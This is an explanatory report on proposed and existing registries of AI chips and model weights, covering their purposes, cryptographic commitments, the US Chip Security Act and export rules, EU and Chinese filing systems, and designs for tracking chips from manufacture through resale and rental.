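# Registries of AI chips and model weights: how they would work, how tampering would show, and how their use could be limited

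## What would a registry of AI chips or model weights be for?

A registry is an official record of who holds which object, kept up to date by reports that the law requires. States keep registries of cars, companies, medicines and nuclear material. In recent years, researchers and legislators have also proposed registries of AI chips and AI models. AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models in data centres. The models are stored as files of numbers called weights. The proposals range from a national database of models to a worldwide ledger of chips under a treaty, and their backers want them for quite different reasons.

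### Chips and weights as things to register

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the industry, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it was released in 2022. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, nearly all made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

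One of those sums, a single addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number used in training measures the size of a training run, and lawmakers have used it to set rules. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as Heim, Anderljung and Belfield explain in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024). Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

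Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers are the weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A copy works as well as the original, and the victim of a theft still has the file.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rated computing hardware high on how easily an outsider can detect it, measure it, and keep someone from using it. They rated trained models low on the first two and medium on the third. Only one user at a time can use a given chip's capacity, whereas any number of people can run copies of the same model.

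Governments have reasons to care about both AI chips and model weights. Chips are the main physical input to AI, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Weights contain a trained model's capabilities, so a thief can get those capabilities without paying to train the model. Sastry and colleagues also note that cheap further training can make a model less safe than its developer made it.

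A chip is in one place at a time, so its registry entry can be right or wrong about where it is, as a car's can. But an entry for weights can establish only that a certain company made a certain file, not that nobody else has a copy.

### Registry, licence, monitoring, control

Arguments about registries often fail to distinguish registration, licensing, monitoring and control. By itself, a registry only records which company holds which chips or models, as a vehicle register records who owns which car. A licence would permit a company to buy chips or begin a training run, as a driving licence permits someone to drive. Monitoring would show what the chips are computing, as a speed camera shows how fast someone is driving. A control would prevent or halt the computation, as a wheel clamp stops a car from being driven.

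Most AI development takes place on rented chips, so a record of who owns them reveals little about who uses them. Hoefer (2025) makes the same point about location in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its coordinates would be the same. Hoefer was criticising the Chip Security Act, an American location-tracking bill that by December 2026 was close to passage as part of the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The objection is sound if a location record is meant to police how people use chips, but much weaker if the record is only meant to show when a chip has gone missing.

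Careful proposals separate the functions. An early one, published in Asterisk magazine in 2023, would have recorded each chip's number and owner in a registry and separately required anyone with many chips to declare large training runs in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists a chip registry, location tracking and on-chip metering of computation as distinct mechanisms.

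In other designs, the line between a registry, monitoring and control is less clear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) asks only for owners and locations, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds a field for each chip's declared purpose. Only monitoring could test whether a chip was used as declared. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location securely in order to function. That requirement would be a control as well as a source of location data, because a chip that failed to prove its location would not work.

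*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model registry that explicitly includes no licensing requirement. Developers would report information they mostly already have before releasing a model to the public. The main means of enforcement would be a rule that third parties may use only registered models, and the second would be fines on developers. This remains a registry as long as the regulator must accept every complete filing. If officials could refuse an entry or delay it for six months, the developer would have no lawful customers until the model was registered, and the registry would in effect be a licensing system.

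### Five purposes and the data each needs

Smuggling is the most immediate reason for a chip registry. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

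A registry would need to detect deception like that alleged in the largest case so far. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes an indictment over servers containing restricted chips. The defendants are presumed innocent. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for its own use, and large numbers of them went on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse to deceive auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moved them onto the replicas. A list of serial numbers alone would not have exposed this, because the replicas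 would have carried the right numbers.

Comparing two records can reveal chips that are unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, while Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to some 86,000 at the sites it checked. The gap of about 50,000 gives investigators a specific question to ask the company, but it does not prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips were diverted. A registry would let officials make this comparison routinely for every large holder. They would need each chip's identifier, owner and location, and a report of every transfer, but they would not need to know what the chip computes.

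A second purpose is to identify who could train a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 30,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, in a little over three months. A regulator concerned only with frontier training can therefore ignore anyone with a few hundred chips. But a list of chip owners would leave out major developers that rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million, and the two companies owned very little of it. The list would show Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle instead. To identify the developers, the registry would have to record large tenants and how much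 capacity each one rents, which is commercially far more sensitive. Even then it would miss some dangerous systems that need much less computing. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

The most demanding use of a registry would be verifying a treaty. If several states agreed to cap the computing capacity each may hold, each would declare its stock, and inspectors would visit the declared sites and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the registry these inspections would rely on, in which owners or data-centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and the entry is updated with each sale. It estimates that such a registry would be feasible in under a year. It also suggests registering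 data centres that draw more than about one megawatt, enough to power some 1,000 H100s, even if they have no AI chips, because operators could convert them later.

A treaty needs a more complete record than export control does, because even a few per cent of chips missing from the record may be the violation. *The Closing Window* therefore urges states to identify existing stockpiles now, before the chips are spread among many small owners. A treaty is also the only purpose on the list that requires a state to open its data to rivals, since foreign inspectors would have to see at least part of the record.

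Informing policy requires much less information, at least for chips. Even national shares of AI computing capacity now have to be estimated from customs and production data. On its *AI chips* page, Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of this capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A registry could replace such estimates with counts and publish totals without naming owners. McKernon and colleagues want more detail for models, with each entry covering size, training compute and data, general architecture, safety test results and security measures. Governments could then forecast progress and decide which models a new rule should apply to.

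The last purpose is to trace a stolen or dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if investigators can attribute harmful output to a particular model, they could work with the company hosting it to shut it down and find out who deployed it. Identifying the deployer depends on the hosting company's customer records, which a registry of weights would not contain. A registry would help when an unknown file of weights turns up on a sharing site. Officials could compare the file with the registered models and learn whose it is, and the developer would learn of the theft. The entry would not identify the thief or help anyone locate other copies, and finding them all is close to hopeless because they can run on so little hardware.

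| Purpose | Object to register | Data it needs | Data it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching smuggled chips | Each chip | Identifier, owner, location, every transfer | What the chip computes |
| Knowing who could train a frontier model | Large groups of chips | Owner, large tenants, capacity in H100-equivalents | Serial numbers, small customers |
| Verifying a treaty that caps capacity | All AI chips, and large data centres | A complete count by site, with access for inspectors | Names of tenants |
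| Informing policy | Chips in total; individual models | National totals; model size, training FLOP, test results | Names of chip owners |
| Tracing a stolen or dangerous model | The file of weights | A fingerprint of the file, the developer's contact details; from hosting companies, customer records | The weights themselves |

No single purpose needs all the information in the third column. A registry built to serve all five purposes would hold all of it, including who rents computing power from whom. Holding more than any one purpose needs makes function creep possible, meaning the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than those it was set up for.

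### Hashes, commitments and signatures

The fingerprint in the table's last row is a hash, a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common hash method, turns any file, from one word to a terabyte of weights, into 64 characters. The value for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 value, and the hash of a large file of weights reveals nothing useful about its contents. A developer can therefore register the hash without sharing the weights.

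A hash alone does not hide a small number. Suppose a data-centre operator wants to put its chip count on record on 1 March without revealing it yet. If it published the hash of "12,000", a rival could hash every number up to a million in about a second and see which one matched. So the operator adds a long random string to the number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. This is a commitment, a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. When an inspector asks for the count in June, the operator hands over the number and the string, and the inspector repeats the calculation. If the operator had changed 12,000 to 9,000 in the meantime, the inspector's result would not match the published value.

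A commitment does not show who made it, so the operator adds a digital signature. It uses a secret key to calculate a value from the exact text of its filing, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check that value. If an official later alters the filing, the check fails. The operator also cannot plausibly deny having signed the original.

These checks establish only what the operator declared. If the building held 15,000 chips on 1 March and the operator declared 12,000, every check would still succeed.

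## Which registries of chips and models do laws and bills already create?

The closest thing the United States has to a legal registry of individual AI chips is a clause in a bill that Congress had not passed at the start of December 2026. Other rules, in the United States and elsewhere, already require companies to report on chips or models, but most of them cover shipments, services or developers and do not record who holds each chip or each copy of the weights.

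### The Chip Security Act

Huizenga, Foster and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips, as the think tank CSIS explains in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Officials would then study further mechanisms, such as anti-tamper features or ways to slow chips down, and could require them within two years.

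Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), in its June 2026 version, would let the Secretary of Commerce "maintain a record" of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each one. The Secretary could also verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, ships, guards or oversees a chip going abroad. The registry clause is easy to miss because it comes under the heading "enforcement authority", after fifteen pages on security mechanisms.

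All of these powers are optional. The Secretary must require some security mechanism on exported chips, but could decide not to build the record, or could build it without further approval from Congress. The text contains no mention of serial numbers and no schedule for updating entries.

The bill covers chips and servers for data centres, which it identifies by their export-control classification numbers. It leaves out central processing units, network switches and anything that companies neither design nor market for data-centre use. Its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, where most AI computing capacity is. A record with such a large gap could still help to catch smugglers, but it would be of little use for verifying a treaty or finding out who could train a frontier model.

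Several of the bill's limits are weaker than they first appear. The bill says that nothing in it may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This wording does not order or forbid these measures, and another item in the same list preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law. The exclusion of domestic chips is worded the same way. The department could demand data only on chips going abroad, but the clause on records refers simply to covered products, so on a literal reading the department could record domestic chips if it obtained the data some other way.

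The bill also sets no limit on the purposes for which the record could be used, and it does not say which other agencies could consult it or how long the department could keep an entry. It borrows two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One exempts licensing information from public-records requests, so the public would not see the record unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. The other exempts most decisions from the ordinary court review of government agencies.

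### How the text changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, doubled the first deadline to a year. It also removed two items from the list of topics for officials to study: workload verification, meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The first would have been a step towards monitoring and the second a step towards control. Neither appears in the June 2026 text.

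The record clause remained after these cuts and later became broader. In the July 2025 draft, only companies with an export licence or other authorisation had to supply data for the record. By June 2026 the duty could extend along the whole supply chain. A separate reporting duty became weaker over the same period. The earlier draft required licence holders to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the later draft, the final rule "may include" a duty to report when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

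The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. That version required mechanisms to verify diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The June text replaced that standard with consistency with the recommendations of a Commerce Department report, due 210 days after enactment. It also lets the Secretary waive any of the requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, on finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that existing export powers have not dealt with foreign competition from uncovered chips.

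*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp improvement in the bill's prospects in November, after a scandal involving Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the unexplained gap in its chip count, fuelled a push from both parties to put chip controls into the annual defence bill. In its account, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to include the Chip Security Act on 3 December, and unnamed people told Eastland that the act had undergone "minimal changes".

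Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text when Eastland reported this, so nobody outside the negotiations could say whether it included the record clause. "Minimal changes" is an encouraging sign for the clause's supporters, but those changes could still include deleting the clause, which is only three lines long. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised the bill as saying that any chip leaving the country should be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", which is much less information than the location and end-user of every chip. If the June timetable is unchanged, a final rule would be due about a year after the president signs the defence bill.

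### The industry's objection and the sponsors' reply

Chip companies have criticized the tracking technology far more than the record. In a letter to the committee, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies urged lawmakers to have experts at the US standards agency NIST and in the industry evaluate the technology before Congress wrote any requirement into law. They warned that untested requirements could come at too great a cost and still not achieve their goals. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and said that rushing to legislate them could undermine global trust in American chips.

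Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that Nvidia had told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Foster recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, pointed to working prototypes on H100 chips. It also accused the trade bodies of setting a trap by asking for proof that tracking works at global scale while opposing the deployment that could provide it.

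Nvidia has since publicly undercut the claim of infeasibility. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland reports can track the location of processors for American government audits. A company could also satisfy the June text without tracking software, through periodic audits or through attestations by a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for.

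The worry about trust is harder to answer, because a foreign buyer may dislike having its chips in an American government record whether an inspector or software supplies the entry.

Some critics find the bill too weak. Rehman objects that it calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The defendants in the New York case allegedly used thousands of replica servers to prepare for audits. Foster has in mind a stricter measure for 2027 which, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), would require a licence to operate advanced chips and require each chip to verify its licence before connecting. The present bill would let officials locate a smuggled chip but not disable it.

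### The November 2026 rule

While Congress negotiated, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It addresses a gap that a record of owners would leave, since a Chinese company can rent restricted chips in another country without owning them.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.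 That many H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 10^25 operations, the threshold for the EU's extra requirements.

The control also applies after chips are delivered. A data centre that later starts renting this much capacity to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years ago. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked sites count together, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the capacity between buildings.

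Private companies will keep much of the information this produces. Exporters must obtain, and be able to provide, details of a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them. If the data centre will not supply these details, the law presumes that the exporter knows of the prohibited use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Many companies will therefore hold separate files on large tenants, which officials can ask to see but nobody has to combine.

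A second part of the rule does create a central stream of reports. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports them every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of these reports:

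- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock-keeping code
- the processing performance, the quantity and the date

These fields would let officials count the chips of each type that a company had received in, say, Malaysia, and compare the count with what an inspector found there. But the list does not include a serial number, which would identify a single unit, only a stock-keeping code, which identifies a type of product. So an official could not use these reports to tell whether a particular chip in Shenzhen had gone to Kuala Lumpur first.

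The part of the rule about rented computing may exceed the Bureau's legal authority. The Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity alone fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A successful legal challenge on those grounds would threaten the data-centre control but would be less likely to affect the monthly reports, which concern ordinary exports of hardware.

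### Weights in American federal law

The same rule formally removed the only American export control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration had created this control, classification 4E091, in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered the unpublished weights of the most powerful closed models, and exporting them would in many cases have required a licence. Licence applications would have given officials a partial record of which weights crossed borders and who received them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the control was never tested.

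An earlier measure, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required more. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Each company had to report its training plans, its safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and how it protected them. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, also had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

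These duties amounted to a small registry of both weights and hardware. It covered large clusters rather than single chips, and it relied entirely on what companies declared. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never completed that rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as a president can do with any executive order.

### California, New York and the FRONTIER Act

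California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on publication than on filing. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, with stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on its website with the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The larger developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish the framework they use to manage those risks.

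Developers send other information privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government.

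SB 53 would be a poor tool for tracing stolen weights, because its definition of a critical safety incident covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model and no one was hurt, that part of the definition would not require the developer to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports.

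The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would send independent assessors to work on site at AI developers instead of requiring forms. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the revised outline of the bill that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, published on 19 November 2026. The main duties would fall on developers that build the most powerful models and have spent at least $5 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. Assessors would have access to internal models and staff, and would judge the developer's controls for each kind of catastrophic risk. Developers would choose their own assessors at first, and the Commerce Department would assign them once it had licensed enough. If an assessor found a problem and the developer responded inadequately, then after notice and a hearing the department could order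 the developer to act.

On-site assessors would see unreleased models, which California's release reports leave out. But their findings would not automatically go into a list that other officials could search. The outline would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as its own rules, so California's and New York's reports could continue alongside the assessments.

### Europe's list and China's filings

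The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models that meet the Act's test for "systemic risk", and to keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the company may argue that such a model poses no systemic risk.

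The Act does not say what the list must contain beyond the models themselves. The developer keeps more detailed information, including a model's architecture, number of weights, training data and training compute, in a technical file and hands it over on request. Neither the notification nor the technical file has to include a hash of the weights. If an unknown model turned up on a sharing site, the Commission would have the names of the likely developers but no hash to compare it with.

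The AI Act also provides for a second database, which covers AI systems in uses the law calls high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The database would list a hiring tool built on someone else's model, but not the model itself. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must register it, giving the provider's contact details, the system's name, intended purpose, inputs and basic logic, and the countries where it is available. Anyone may search these entries, except those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

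Registration was due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. It also proposed that providers should no longer have to register a system in a listed area if they conclude it is not high-risk. Outsiders would then be unable to use the database to check a company's decision to exempt itself.

China has the longest experience of requiring companies to register algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, within ten working days of starting their service. They submit the type of algorithm, its field of use and a security self-assessment. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended filing to generative AI services with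 the same potential influence. The regulator publishes lists that name each model and the company behind it. It had counted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier.

For generative AI, the Chinese registry is in effect a licensing system. The company submits a security assessment, officials test the service, and the company may not launch it to the public until they accept the filing. The generative AI rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A powerful model that a company keeps in-house could therefore be missing from the Chinese list, although the American order of 2023 would have covered it if its training run was large enough.

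The table compares the measures that require companies to report to an authority. The FRONTIER Act is absent because its outline relies on assessors.

| Measure | Object | Trigger | Keeper | Data fields | Public access | Stated limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text (bill) | Data-centre chips | Export or transfer abroad | US Commerce Department, if it chooses | Location, current end-user | None by default | Confidentiality under export law; no purpose limitation |
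| US rule of November 2026, monthly reports | Chip shipments to American-owned companies in five countries | Each shipment made without a licence | US Commerce Department | Parties and parents, destination, product, performance, quantity, date | None by default | Confidentiality under export law |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Large models and computing clusters | 10^26 FLOP in training; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | US Commerce Department | Training plans, test results, possession and protection of weights; cluster location and power | None | None in the order beyond existing law |
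| California's SB 53 | Frontier models and safety incidents | Release of a model; an incident; quarterly summaries | Developer's website; Office of Emergency Services | Uses, restrictions, risk assessments, incident details | Release reports public; reports to the state exempt | Incident reports may go to other state and federal bodies |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | A safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident details | Safety frameworks public | Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish |
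| EU list of models with systemic risk | General-purpose models | Meeting the test, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Evidence that the model meets the test | List public, notifications not | Confidentiality; authorities may request only strictly necessary data |
| EU high-risk database | AI systems in listed uses | Before going on the market | European Commission | Provider, purpose, inputs, basic logic, countries | Public, except policing, migration and border entries | Personal data only where necessary |
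| China's filings | Public-facing algorithms and generative AI services | Start of service for algorithms; before launch for generative AI | Cyberspace Administration of China | Algorithm type, field of use, security assessment | Names of models and companies | Officials must keep trade secrets and personal data confidential |

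## How would a chip registry work from factory to scrapping?

No law yet requires individual AI chips to be tracked through their whole lives, but several published designs for registries would. In all of them, someone reports to the registry whenever a chip leaves the factory, changes hands or is scrapped, and ideally someone with different interests confirms the report.

Two of these designs are detailed enough to compare closely. One is a proposal for an international non-profit called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, which would record who owns AI chips everywhere. (A GPU is the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI.) The other is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for a coalition led by the United States and China that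 would ban large training runs. Its registry is meant to let each side check that the other has no hidden chips.

### Manufacture

Manufacturers would make the first report. Under OHGOOD, they would automatically send the registry each new chip's identifier and technical details. Most already give their chips serial numbers, so this would add little work.

This entry is the easiest to secure because so few companies can make the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC dominates fabrication, two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

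Estimates differ on how many companies would have to report. The research organisation Convergence Analysis found that an American registration rule would need the cooperation of only two or three vendors, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists six companies as the minimum: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The longer list is safer because several of these companies design chips mainly for their own data centres, and a registry that recorded chips only from their first sale would miss any that are never sold.

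A concentrated supply chain also lets a registry check the manufacturer's report against other companies' figures. TSMC knows how many processors it fabricated, the packaging firm how many it assembled, and the memory makers how much memory they delivered. If a designer registered 900,000 chips but its suppliers had delivered parts for a million, the designer would have to show that the other 100,000 had failed testing. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every stage from fabrication to assembly, and halting AI chip production at any plant where monitoring is not feasible.

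The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a February 2024 announcement of a report by nineteen experts, describes a similar registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. It warns that this could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". The experts are less worried in the report itself. They compare ghost chips to home-made guns without serial numbers, but think a secret factory anywhere near the state of the art would be very hard to build and existing factories are unlikely to under-report their output. A black market seems more plausible in chips that drop out of the registry later or never entered it. Owners would have to make the first entry for the millions of chips already in use, and old sales records would be the main check on those entries.

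### Sale and resale

OHGOOD would require the buyer to confirm each transfer of a chip, because a seller could claim to have delivered a thousand chips to a customer while keeping them or sending them elsewhere. The seller also cannot prove that it no longer holds a chip, whereas the buyer can show that it does. Preferably, both parties would approve the details before the registry entry changed. They would have about seven days to report the transfer. To prevent purchases through shell companies, the registry would check each company's identity when the company opened an account and require it to declare its true owners.

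This protects against a dishonest seller but not against a seller and buyer working together. In the New York smuggling case, the buyer was allegedly part of the scheme, so it would have confirmed every delivery. But confirming them would have made it answerable for the chips. Belfield calls for a "chain of custody", a paper trail in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip. Each company in the chain would then have a reason to be careful about the next one.

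The treaty draft would require governments to announce any planned movement of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, rather than report it afterwards, and the coalition's technical body would have to approve it. Inspectors could watch the chips leave and arrive. Sales within and between member states would normally be approved, but the need for approval still makes this a licensing system, and every buyer would wait at least two weeks for its chips. OHGOOD's rule is much less of a burden on honest companies, but it gives a smuggler a week's head start.

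Resellers are a weak point in both designs. A distributor may hold boxed servers for only a few days before passing them on. The OHGOOD proposal concedes that requiring resellers to install every chip and obtain a cryptographic signature from it would probably be unworkable, so they would be confirming the information on the labels and delivery notes.

Resale abroad also raises a legal problem. Convergence Analysis says the United States already makes American companies report transfers of defence goods, but has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. It could stretch the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and cut off companies that refused to report. Convergence Analysis expects that allies would object strongly. The United States would therefore have the least authority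 over sales between foreign companies, which smugglers have the most reason to hide.

A registry could still detect smuggling without learning of every sale. Epoch AI notes that a smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold. Nobody would report the resale in China, but the diversion would leave a registered holder who could not show that they still had the chip.

### Rental

OHGOOD would treat a rental as a temporary transfer, so that the registry shows who uses rented chips. The cloud company would report each rental within seven days of its start, and later its end date and any extension. Some customers rent by the hour, so a customer could authorise the cloud company once to file all of that customer's rentals. For low-risk customers, the registry would hold only a reference number that investigators could follow up.

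Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, would leave most of this information with the cloud companies. They borrow the idea from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their clients are. Cloud companies would have to do the same for customers whose total use of computing power approached a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggest setting at first around the amount used to train a model like GPT-4. Belfield puts that amount at 2 × 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about two months to perform that many, or some 14 million chip-hours. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could track this use without seeing a customer's code or data.

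Above the threshold, the cloud company would verify the customer's incorporation, address, directors and senior managers. It would also identify the people who ultimately control the business, including their nationality, home address and official identity number. The customer would state in general terms what it wanted the computing power for and name anyone to whom it sublet capacity. The cloud company would keep these records but tell the government only about customers who matched an official high-risk profile. Warning signs could include appearing on a sanctions list, having unexplained funding, or requesting far more computing power than today's leading models need.

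The stated purpose is the hardest item to verify. Some cloud providers design their services so that they cannot see what customers are doing. Heavy use of computing power doesn't show whether a customer is training a model or running one, because both can take a lot of it. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants the chips connected, which the order usually specifies.

Customers could evade such rules as some bank customers have. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts, which is known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide 14 million chip-hours among five cloud companies, each of which would see fewer than three million. The companies could detect this by sharing customer records, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. The best argument for a central registry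 of rentals is that it would show the total, but it would also hold every large developer's computing plans in one place.

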